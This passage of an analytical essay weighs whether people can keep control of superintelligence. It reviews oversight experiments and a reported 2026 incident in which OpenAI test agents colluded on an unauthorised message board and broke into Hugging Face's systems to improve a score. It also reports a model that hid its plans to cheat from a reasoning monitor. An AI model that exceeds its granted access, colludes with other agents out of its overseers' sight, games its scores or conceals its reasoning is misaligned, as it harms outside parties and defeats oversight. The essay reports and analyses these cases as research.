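Some details are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved models more as overseers than as opponents. Opponents gained more only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models wrote working flaws more often but were no better at hiding them.

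Engels and colleagues also studied a ladder of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so a ladder helps only if the smaller gaps make up for the extra chances to fail. Ladders work best when supervision is already easier than evasion. If general ability improves both sides equally and an overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, overseeing an opponent 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two steps of 200 points. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage, the success rate against the same opponent is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four.

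Control also has to last. If each round of supervision fails with probability p, and a single failure ends control permanently, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With one round a year, the chance of having lost control would reach 50% in about seven years if p is 10%, and in about 69 years if p is 1%.

These games are weak proxies for supervising a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues got the percentages by fitting lines to the results and assuming that the lines continue. They told the models to deceive, which may differ from deception that a model learns in training. The backdoors were often obvious to a human reader. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped, and in 12% of the games that model introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which style of answer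 people like. The exact figures are unreliable, and a 400-point difference between two chatbots is weak evidence about a machine far beyond any human. The study still gives a reason to doubt that weak systems can supervise much stronger ones by default.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped supervision outside a game when, during a test of cybersecurity skills at OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents had done in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices.

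Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and colleagues report that agents used the board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 logged events. The intruders had gained administrator control of parts of its internal systems and could have changed its private source code, but the company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

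Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It told the police and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report in August described related activity before the break-in, including unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. The company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had also entered other organisations' systems.

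The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". They were trying to get a better result on a test. This is close to Wiener's 1960 fear of a machine that pursues the goal it was given in ways its makers never wanted.

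Developers' ability to notice such behaviour depends on monitorability, the degree to which they can see what a model is doing and why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text for signs of trouble, but it is a fragile source of information. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its plans. OpenAI said in 2026 that monitorability had declined. If the decline continues, people will understand AI systems less just when they need that understanding to detect and correct faults.

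The break-in is good evidence that a leading developer could not keep its agents within the limits it had set, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence could not be controlled. People were still able to stop these agents. OpenAI had also ignored warnings, and a failure caused by carelessness does not prove that careful people would fail too. Aguirre could reply that he predicts such carelessness under competitive pressure, and that the builders of a superintelligence would face the same pressure.

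Several facts that would help to settle this are missing. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of such incidents should establish, among other things, whether agents actively tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them this behaviour. If developers can trace the behaviour to a fault in training and remove it, the incident will resemble an early air crash that engineers learned from. If the behaviour returns in new forms after every repair, the pessimists will have a much better case. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

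### Reasons to think people can keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in charge. They reject the idea of AI as a rival mind. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. In their view, AI systems gain power mainly when people give them access to money, machinery and authority, and people usually want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks first. They argue that a system that would cause a catastrophe by taking an order too literally would have failed long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

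On this view, people can keep control without first solving alignment, by using methods that engineers already know. They can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

The newsletter Understanding AI makes the related point that strategic decisions matter more than tactical ones. A driverless taxi makes every second-by-second choice on the road, but a person decides where it should go. Similarly, a military drone might choose its own manoeuvres while generals choose its targets. One reader objected that this assumes a limit to AI's intelligence, because an AI that made better tactical decisions might eventually make better strategic ones too. This is a fair objection to the claim that people will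 always be better strategists, but it is weaker if people keep strategic decisions because they want to choose their own aims. They would then have to accept worse results.

The events at Hugging Face partly count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. But ordinary security work detected and contained the attack, and ordinary diligence at OpenAI might have prevented it, which supports their argument. Their argument is also partly a forecast that superintelligence, as its opponents imagine it, will not arrive in the foreseeable future. Someone could accept everything they say about the tools for controlling today's AI and still doubt that those tools could control a system much more capable than the people using them. A system that understood it was being tested might also behave well on minor tasks so that people would trust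 it with major ones.

Other critics attack the quality of the literature on loss of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results in two large databases of academic journals. They judged many of the claims bold but unsupported, including models of runaway growth and calculations of when catastrophe would become unavoidable. Many papers treated AI as a humanlike competitor. Some made loss of control depend on consciousness, and one supposed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics on which any powerful AI would depend.

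This is a useful warning to technological conservatives who cite the number of papers on their side. But Bareis and colleagues assess how plausible the claims are, and accept that nobody can prove or disprove them. They searched in September 2024, so their sample predates the 2025 oversight experiments and the break-in. They included only peer-reviewed articles, although they note that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and other work without peer review. Aguirre's example of the slow chief executive also does not depend on any assumption about consciousness, and his third argument is about companies and politics.

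AI developers are more hopeful and propose using AI to solve the problem. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. It disbanded the team responsible a year later, but developers including Anthropic are still pursuing the idea. If thousands of automated researchers could work on safety at once, safety research might keep pace with capability, and Bostrom's expectation that it will speed up after AGI arrives would be more plausible.

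The difficulty with automated safety research is checking the results. It could be very productive for safety methods that people can test on problems whose answers they already know. But people cannot test in advance whether a method will hold for a system stronger than any that exists. They would have to judge the argument for the method, and the AI that produced the argument might be better at persuading them than at being right. The agents in the July incident were working for a score and looked for ways to get it that their makers had not intended, and an automated safety researcher whose work was scored could do the same.

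Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, would avoid the problem by building a different kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would form theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer was. The system would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. People could use it for scientific research or as a guard on other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. This resembles the Harm check in the computability argument, except that it gives probabilities and is not expected to be right every time.

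Opponents of superintelligence have long worried that an AI could do harm merely by answering questions. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky which suggests that such a system could manipulate its users. They also mention Yampolskiy's proposal to allow it only yes-or-no answers. Bengio replies that a system without goals has no motive to manipulate anyone. His argument depends on whether training can produce a very capable system without goals, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

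Even if the design works, people could still turn the question-answering system into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve some aim, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. Companies would have a strong reason to write that program, because customers pay for AI that gets things done.

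## Why control is treated as a limit and not traded against benefits

Nobody yet knows whether people could control a superintelligence. Technological conservatives treat human control as a hard limit that no benefit can justify breaking, whereas an economist would weigh the chance that control would fail against the benefits of building one.

### Three ways to count a loss of control

A weighted trade-off gives everything a finite weight, so a large enough benefit can outweigh even a loss of control. Bostrom's calculations about when to launch a superintelligence work this way.

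Lexical priority is named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes it as the view that one reason always takes precedence over some lesser good, however much of that good is available. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies this structure to catastrophic environmental harm.

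Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) uses the term "side constraint" for a restriction on what a person may do, as opposed to a goal they should promote. If killing an innocent person violates a side constraint, nobody may do it even to stop someone else from killing two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could build a superintelligence, but building it would create a 5% risk that people permanently lose control. In one case, nobody else can build one. In the other, a rival will build one with a 20% risk of the same outcome unless the company builds one first.

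| Structure | No rival | Rival with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted trade-off | Build if the benefits outweigh a 5% risk | Build, for similar benefits at a lower risk |
| Lexical priority | Do not build, because 5% is more than zero | Build, because 5% is less than 20% |
| Side constraint | Do not build | Do not build, whatever the rival does |

AI companies often say that it is better for a careful developer to reach superintelligence first. Lexical priority allows this argument, and several companies can make it at once, each believing that its own system would be the safest. Only the side constraint rules it out. But if a less careful rival would go ahead anyway, a company that respects the constraint allows the more dangerous system to be built first.

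Nozick himself was not sure that side constraints always hold. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) points out that he left open in a footnote whether people may violate a right in extreme cases. A race to build a superintelligence would be among the most extreme cases.

### Keeping the means of correction

The simplest argument for a limit is that people who lost control of a superintelligence would also lose the means to correct any later mistake. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all future use of his freedom in a single act. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, so a majority cannot vote away later majorities' power to change their minds.

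This is a good reason to value control very highly, but it doesn't show that control has infinite value. Economists give a finite value to keeping options open. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could also end people's ability to correct mistakes, and a superintelligence might help prevent one. Someone who cared only about preserving that ability would have to compare these dangers, which leads back to lexical priority or a weighted trade-off.

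### Risks that other people have not accepted

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who plays Russian roulette alone risks only his own life. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way those passengers could refuse to fly.

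Yet people impose risks on one another all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. Most people accept this because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from road transport, and elected governments make the rules. Consent still affects how much risk people will tolerate. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them.

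A company that builds a superintelligence on its own authority does badly by these standards. It may offer large benefits, but the risk could be high and no electorate has agreed to it. If people did agree, most of the objection would no longer apply. For example, if a world referendum accepted a 5% risk in return for a cure for ageing, only the outvoted minority could still object that they had not consented. The argument therefore restricts who may decide more than how much risk they may accept.

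Supporters of superintelligence can also argue that people with fatal diseases have not consented to a ban. One reply is that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them. That reply works for a company that decides not to build superintelligence, but less well for a government that stops others from building it, because the government would be preventing a possible rescue.

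### Living under a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. He called this freedom as non-domination. A slave with a kind master may never receive a cruel order, but he is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and the slave has to keep him happy.

A superintelligence might give people long, rich and healthy lives, but if they couldn't overrule it, they would depend on its continuing goodwill. This applies even to a perfectly aligned system. Sam Altman made a similar point about pets when he said "I don't want to be a Labrador" in an interview that Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* describes.

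A defender of benevolent machines could answer that only an agent who might choose to interfere can dominate anyone, so a machine unable to turn against people would restrict them more like a mountain range than a master. This is reasonable in theory, but people would have to know that the machine's goals could never change, and developers cannot establish that even for today's systems.

Another difficulty is that people already live under powers they cannot check. The presidents of the United States and Russia could each order a nuclear attack that would kill millions of people, most of whom never voted for them. Pettit also treats non-domination as a goal for governments to promote, so he would allow a little domination in one place to prevent more elsewhere. His account gives people a strong reason to keep control, but it does not support treating control as a side constraint.

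### When the risk is never zero

People can never be certain that they will keep control of an advanced AI system. Yampolskiy concludes that the best they can hope for is safer AI, and that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". If so, treating control as a strict limit seems to forbid advanced AI altogether.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed that uncertainty causes trouble for any absolute prohibition. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he is causing the avalanche on purpose. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person could follow one of three rules:

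- Never shoot if there is any chance that he is innocent. Applied to AI, this rule would forbid today's chatbots, since nobody can prove that they carry no risk at all.
- Hold back only if he is certainly innocent. This would permit almost any AI system, because nobody is ever certain that people will lose control.
- Hold back if the chance that he is innocent exceeds some threshold. This is the only one of the three that could work as a practical limit on AI.

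The trouble with a threshold is that permissible risks add up. Suppose governments forbid any step in AI development that has more than a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control. A company then releases ten increasingly powerful models, each with an independent risk of 0.9%. Every release is legal, but the chance of losing control at some point is

1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 8.6%.

A company that wanted to take an 8.6% risk could therefore get permission by splitting it into ten parts. Something similar can happen by accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations now measure only marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline. If the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

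Jackson and Smith rejected the threshold because it permits each of the ten releases on its own but prohibits all ten together, which is contradictory advice.

### Counting the steps together

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied that the threshold works if the prohibition protects individuals. Lee-Stronach explains their reply with the example of a doctor who gives two patients a drug that might harm them. Each patient can object to their own risk, but no one can object to the combined risk because no one person bears it.

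This doesn't help with superintelligence, because all ten releases endanger the same eight billion people, and each of them faces the full 8.6% risk. A 1% limit on each person's risk would also allow a system that was certain to kill 72 million people chosen at random, because each person's risk would be about 0.9%. Huemer makes a similar objection with a missile that will destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random.

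Governments could deal with the problem more directly by setting a lifetime risk budget, such as 1% for the whole of AI development. Ten equal steps could then carry a risk of only about 0.1% each. Huemer thinks that such cumulative limits do not work as a general principle. In criminal justice, for example, millions of trials would together exceed the limit even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of it. A jury that had already convicted one doubtful defendant might also need stronger evidence against the next.

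Huemer's example is less convincing when applied to AI. A society cannot close its courts, but it can stop building more powerful AI. Appeal courts can correct some wrongful convictions, and a single wrongful conviction does not end the justice system. A permanent loss of control over AI could happen only once, so it makes sense to limit the chance that it ever happens.

Deciding whose risks should count towards the budget is harder. If ten companies each had their own 1%, the total would be about 9.6%. If they shared 1%, the first company could use nearly all of it, which would give every company a reason to hurry. Somebody would need the authority to divide it up. A lifetime budget would also run out eventually, after which only steps with no risk would be allowed. A yearly budget would avoid that, but, as with repeated rounds of supervision, even a small yearly risk would eventually make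 a loss of control likely.

Lee-Stronach defends absolute moral theories in another way. He thinks that under most of them, whether an action is forbidden can depend on the available alternatives. If one drug might kill a patient and the only other drug certainly will, the doctor should give the first, even if she would normally consider it too dangerous to use. That is sound advice for a doctor with only two drugs, but a company that claims to face the same choice with a rival may also be able to support an agreement that stops them both.

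Huemer would give up absolute priority. If a guaranteed loss of control counts against an action with finite weight W, then a probability p of losing control counts with weight p × W. Ten such risks then count roughly ten times as much as one, and the contradiction disappears. W can be so large that only extraordinary benefits would outweigh it.

Huemer's approach is more coherent than an absolute ban, but someone must estimate p, W and the benefits, and at present that would usually be the company that hopes to profit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that promoters of AI have already replaced agreed risk tolerances with arms-race logic, which favours faster adoption and lower safety standards. A judge must withdraw from a case in which she has a financial stake, even if she would have judged it fairly. A hard limit on AI could work in the same way, by taking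 the calculation away from people who stand to gain from the result. I think this is the strongest justification for a hard limit, because it does not depend on control having infinite value. It would also allow an independent body to change the limit if the evidence improved.

### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell has proposed a number for the limit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports his December 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to "1 in 100 million per year", about the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. Over a century, this is about one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the annual risk is equivalent to an average of 80 deaths a year.

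Russell would require developers to show that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold before they deploy a product. According to The New World, he compares this with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year, and says some AI company heads put the risk of extinction closer to one in ten. If that is a yearly risk, it is ten million times his limit. If it is the total over ten years, the yearly risk is about a million times his limit. NDTV reports that he has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

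The comparison with asteroids only partly justifies Russell's limit. People live with asteroid risk because they have had little choice, and space agencies now spend money to reduce it. Someone who counted only people now alive would also find the limit far too strict, because delaying better medicine by a year could lead to many more than 80 deaths. The limit makes sense if extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, or if companies have no right to impose such a risk on others.

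Nobody can yet show that an AI system meets this standard. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because people do not understand how these systems work. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that some uses of AI, such as emergency response, have no accident record that could be used to derive an acceptable failure rate. It also notes that no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI.

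For now, then, Russell's standard would amount to a ban on superintelligence. The number is still useful because it shows what kind of evidence could end the ban. A few months of good behaviour in tests could never support a claim that the risk is as low as one in 100 million, so developers would need something closer to a proof, or a detailed understanding of how the system works.

### Technologies people already accept

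The limit applies only to a permanent loss of control by people in general. Critics object that a strict limit would forbid cars, aircraft and nuclear power, all of which kill people. But a car crash, though terrible for the people involved, leaves everyone else able to change the speed limit or redesign the road.

Some accepted technologies also have hard limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation standard that the chance of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these figures, operators weigh the cost of further safety measures against the benefit. AI regulators could likewise set a ceiling on risk that no benefit could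 justify exceeding, and allow ordinary trade-offs below it.

Electricity grids are a harder case because switching off a national grid for a month would cause many deaths, so a grid fails one of the tests of controllability. A technological conservative can answer that engineers understand grids and replace them piece by piece, and that a grid does not resist being repaired.

There is no such answer for nuclear weapons. The chance that they will destroy civilisation in a given year is almost certainly higher than one in 100 million, and no country can remove the danger alone. Anyone who defends Russell's limit as a universal rule must therefore either condemn nuclear weapons too or allow an exception for countries whose rivals already have them. An AI company could try to claim the same exception.

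### Machines with interests of their own

Controlling a superintelligence might also wrong it. In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that an AI with a humanlike mind would deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. They thought its makers might owe it more than they owe a stranger, as parents owe more to their own child. If a superintelligence could suffer or care about its future, people who rewrote its goals and shut it down whenever they liked would be treating it as a slave.

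Pettit's argument makes this problem worse for technological conservatives, because if a kind master wrongs the people he dominates, kind human masters would also wrong a machine with comparable interests. Designers could try to make the machine want to serve, but Schwitzgebel and Garza object to this too, since few people would think slavery acceptable if someone had bred the slaves to enjoy it.

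Some forms of control might still be fair. People with dangerous infections have full moral rights, yet governments can quarantine them temporarily. Developers could also pause an AI system without erasing it, which would be more like putting it to sleep than killing it. But technological conservatives want human control of AI to be permanent, unlike a quarantine.

Their best answer is that people should not build such a machine if they could neither control it without wronging it nor safely leave it uncontrolled. Not building it would wrong no machine. This answer would come too late for a system that already had interests. People would then have to justify controlling it much as they justify restricting one another, and a hard limit could require them to commit a serious wrong. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has interests, so developers could be in this position without realising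 it.

### What company leaders mean by a limit

Company leaders have begun to describe control as a limit. In early November 2026, according to The Tribune, Altman wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. At the end of November, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported on an OpenAI essay that said the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

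Read literally, these statements describe a hard limit, because they allow no benefit to justify a loss of control. But Altman requires a "strong case" without saying how strong it must be or who would judge it. Other companies' commitments have similar gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing thresholds for AI are mostly qualitative or based on what a model can do, so they do not state how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 8% on defining its risk tolerance.

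*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes replacing companies' differing thresholds with shared numerical limits where possible. For misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it recommends basing these limits on expected harm. That would let outsiders compare companies and check their claims. But a small chance of a vast disaster can have the same expected harm as a large chance of a lesser one, so a permanent loss of control would still need a separate limit.

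The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others continued to release more advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace. But OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that OpenAI will give up something for safety, but it doesn't show that the company treats control as a hard limit, because a company that only weighed control heavily against benefits could have made the same decision.

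A better test is what a company would do if its rivals refused to stop. Russell told Fortune that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, they are trading control against their companies' position and their own jobs. A chief executive who treated control as a limit would stop anyway, even if investors then replaced her with someone who would continue.

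## The objection to superintelligence that does not depend on danger

Some opponents think that building a superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe and obeyed people. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence should stay in force even after developers prove that their system is safe. Senator Sanders announced a permanent ban in September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

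Opponents give four reasons, often mixed together. They argue that a superintelligence would replace people as the ones who shape their world, make work and achievement meaningless, treat a person as a thing to be surpassed, and break down inherited ways of life. These reasons have different premises, and a safe machine would answer some better than others.

### The four objections

Sanders opened an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic by asking whether people should remain masters of the Earth or give way to another dominant species, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може загрожувати людству*. He answered that people around the world should decide the future, and that a few very rich men should not be free to replace them. Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton University, raised the same fear in a July 2026 essay in Compact. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described his goal as "a country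 of geniuses in a data center", which Conti took as an announcement of "our replacement as world-making agents". Conti quoted John Stuart Mill, who asked what would become of a passive people if one man "of superhuman mental activity" managed all their affairs. Mill thought even a kind ruler of this sort would do harm, because people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.

Conti also rejects the future that AI companies present as the best one, in which machines do the work and governments pay everyone a basic income. He thinks this is beneath a species "whose telos [purpose] is to produce and achieve rather than merely to consume". In another essay, *The End of Vocation* (2026), he predicts "more science but fewer, or no, scientists".

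Geoffrey Miller spent most of his talk at the National Conservatism conference on what would happen if humanity survived superintelligence. He expected permanent unemployment, because machines would learn any new job faster than people could retrain. He thought families would then lose their economic purpose, since husbands and wives would no longer depend on each other's earnings and the state would support every child.

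Pope Leo XIV is the best-known source of the objection that a person is not a thing to be surpassed. He signed his encyclical on AI, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. Leo XIV warns against a vision that reduces a person to data, a cog in a machine or a commodity, and insists that nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity, in all its greatness and frailty. Sanders quoted these passages in his Atlantic essay, which the Ukrainian news site inshe.tv summarises.

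Sanders contrasted the pope's words with remarks by technology leaders. He recalled that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he wanted humanity to survive. He also cited a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, which The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes at more length. Altman wrote that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or could find a way to merge with machines. A bootloader is a small program that runs only to start a computer's operating system.

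The concern for inherited ways of life is the most traditionally conservative of the four. Conti compares a society to a house, which remains the same home if it gains a new wing and a new roof over the decades, but not if someone burns it down and builds another overnight. He thinks AI is changing so fast that parents and teachers no longer know what advice to give, and he recalls Burke's fear that if generations lost touch with one another, people would be "little better than the flies of summer". Miller worries about marriage, because he thinks young people who grow used to artificial partners that anticipate their every desire will find no human being worth the trouble.

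### Religious premises and secular ones

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two departments of the Holy See, starts from the belief that intelligence is part of how God created people in his image. LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025) quotes the note's judgment that AI's computing abilities "represent only a fraction" of what the human mind can do. According to the note, AI cannot replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. 9colonne's *The Vatican speaks out artificial intelligence must serve not replace humanity* adds that people should not regard AI as a person or make a god of it.

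None of this leads directly to a ban on superintelligence. If a person's dignity comes from God, a more capable machine cannot reduce it, just as a gifted child does not reduce the dignity of a less gifted brother. The danger to dignity comes from people who start to measure a person's worth by ability. The two departments therefore want people to judge each use of AI by whether it promotes human dignity, a person's vocation and the common good, according to an excerpt from the Vatican note. Leo's rule that nothing may surpass humanity is stricter, because it seems to apply regardless of the use.

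*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, published in The American Mind, a journal of the conservative Claremont Institute, interprets the alignment problem theologically. It calls the problem "original sin in silicon", after the Christian doctrine that human nature has been flawed since people first rebelled against God. Flawed makers would pass on their flawed intentions to a machine with far more power than they have. The danger remains even if the machine is obedient, because it would carry out sinful orders as readily as good ones. The essay's other religious premise, that people are created beings whose task is to fulfil their humanity, not to transcend it, does not depend on danger. The essay still reaches a milder conclusion than Miller's, calling for AI that supports human judgment and for people to consider leaving some capabilities unbuilt, especially those that could escape control.

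Miller calls superintelligence a false god. He says AI developers speak of summoning a "sand-god" (silicon chips come from sand) and hope it will meet even their spiritual needs. Even an atheist, who cannot accuse them of idolatry, can agree that nobody should defer to a machine as unconditionally as a believer defers to God.

Each objection has a religious premise and a secular counterpart:

| Objection | Religious premise | Secular counterpart |
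|---|---|---|
| People would no longer be authors of their world | God gave people the Earth to "till" and "keep" | People should make the decisions that shape their lives |
| Work and achievement would lose their meaning | Work is part of a person's vocation | People want their efforts to make a difference |
| A person would become a thing to be surpassed | Every person bears the image of God | A person's worth does not depend on ability |
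| Inherited ways of life would dissolve | Marriage and worship are sacred | People need customs and advice that still fit the world they live in |

A believer can treat a religious premise as a command that no benefit overrides. The secular counterparts describe things that are good for people, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Cohen's bias towards existing value would strengthen the last of these counterparts.

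Conti's claim that humanity has a telos does not depend on scripture, though many secular readers would deny that a species has a purpose. He also offers evidence they could accept. John Maynard Keynes expected people to more or less stop working once they were rich enough. People are now richer than that and still work, partly because many have rent to pay. But a 2017 study by David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings only modestly. Most people apparently want more from work than money, although the lottery winners still had jobs in which somebody needed them.

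Another secular argument starts from people's instinctive reactions. In 2026 the American Enterprise Institute set up a Council on AI Ethics, mostly of social conservatives, which chose to discuss meaning and purpose rather than the trade-off between speed and safety. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* reports that the council's founding document draws on the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thought ordinary people's disgust at a new technology can contain wisdom they cannot put into words. Kass influenced an attempt to ban human cloning in the United States.

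Disgust is a reason to look more closely at a technology, but it is an unreliable guide to whether the technology is wrong. Kass was also an early critic of in vitro fertilisation, which has since helped millions of families have children and now disgusts few people. Cloning is a weaker precedent than it seems, because many scientists opposed it for the danger to the child.

### A superintelligence that only helps

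A thought experiment can separate these objections from concerns about danger. In it, a superintelligence finds a cure for every disease, obeys every order to stop or change course, and kills nobody. It also leaves every parliament, school, company and church in place.

Medical researchers would still lose the chance to be the person who cured malaria, and a young woman who had hoped to spend her life on the problem would have to find another. But preserving her vocation would require withholding the cure from patients, which hardly anyone would defend to a sick child's parents. The objection about achievement therefore justifies regret in this case, but not refusing the machine.

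The objection is stronger in fields where nobody urgently needs the answers. If historians and astrophysicists did not use superintelligence in their work, the rest of society would lose little. They might also carry on with their research even if a machine could do it better. People still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and still climb Everest, although a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. But climbers and chess players do not expect to discover anything that other people need to know. If a machine could answer a historian's question in a second, working out the answer without it would be closer to a pastime, like doing a crossword.

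An obedient machine would leave people with the final say, but whether they still shaped their world would depend on what they asked it to do. A politician can approve every line of a ghostwritten memoir without having written it. If a parliament decided to eliminate malaria and the machine supplied the vaccine, legislators would be governing much as before. If they asked the machine what the country should want and voted for whatever it suggested, Mill's fear would have come true even though the parliament still existed.

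Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* questions whether most people have much say in how their world is run today. It replies to Sanders from the left, noting that humans organised the slave trade and presided over famines in Ireland and Bengal, and suggests that a wiser machine might govern better than the people in charge. This is a fair challenge to anyone who speaks of "humanity" as if it ruled itself. But slaves and colonial subjects wanted a share in governing, and a better master would not have given them one. The complaint therefore supports spreading power more widely, which Sanders also wants.

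The objection to building machines that surpass people is mainly about the builders' motives. Developers who wanted to create humanity's successor would deserve the pope's criticism, but others might build the same system to cure malaria, without contempt for anyone. Altman wrote in May that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". If he means it, the objection no longer applies to him, regardless of what he wrote in 2017. Motives are a poor basis for a law, because a company can quickly change its stated purpose. Being surpassed in ability is also not always an insult. Calculators outdo everyone at arithmetic, and many parents hope their children will outdo them at most things.

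The fourth objection still applies, because the imaginary machine's cures alone would change institutions that it is supposed to leave in place. Under the assumptions of Bostrom's model, people could expect to live for about 1,400 years. A couple's promise to stay together until death would mean something very different, and a judge appointed for life might serve for a thousand years.

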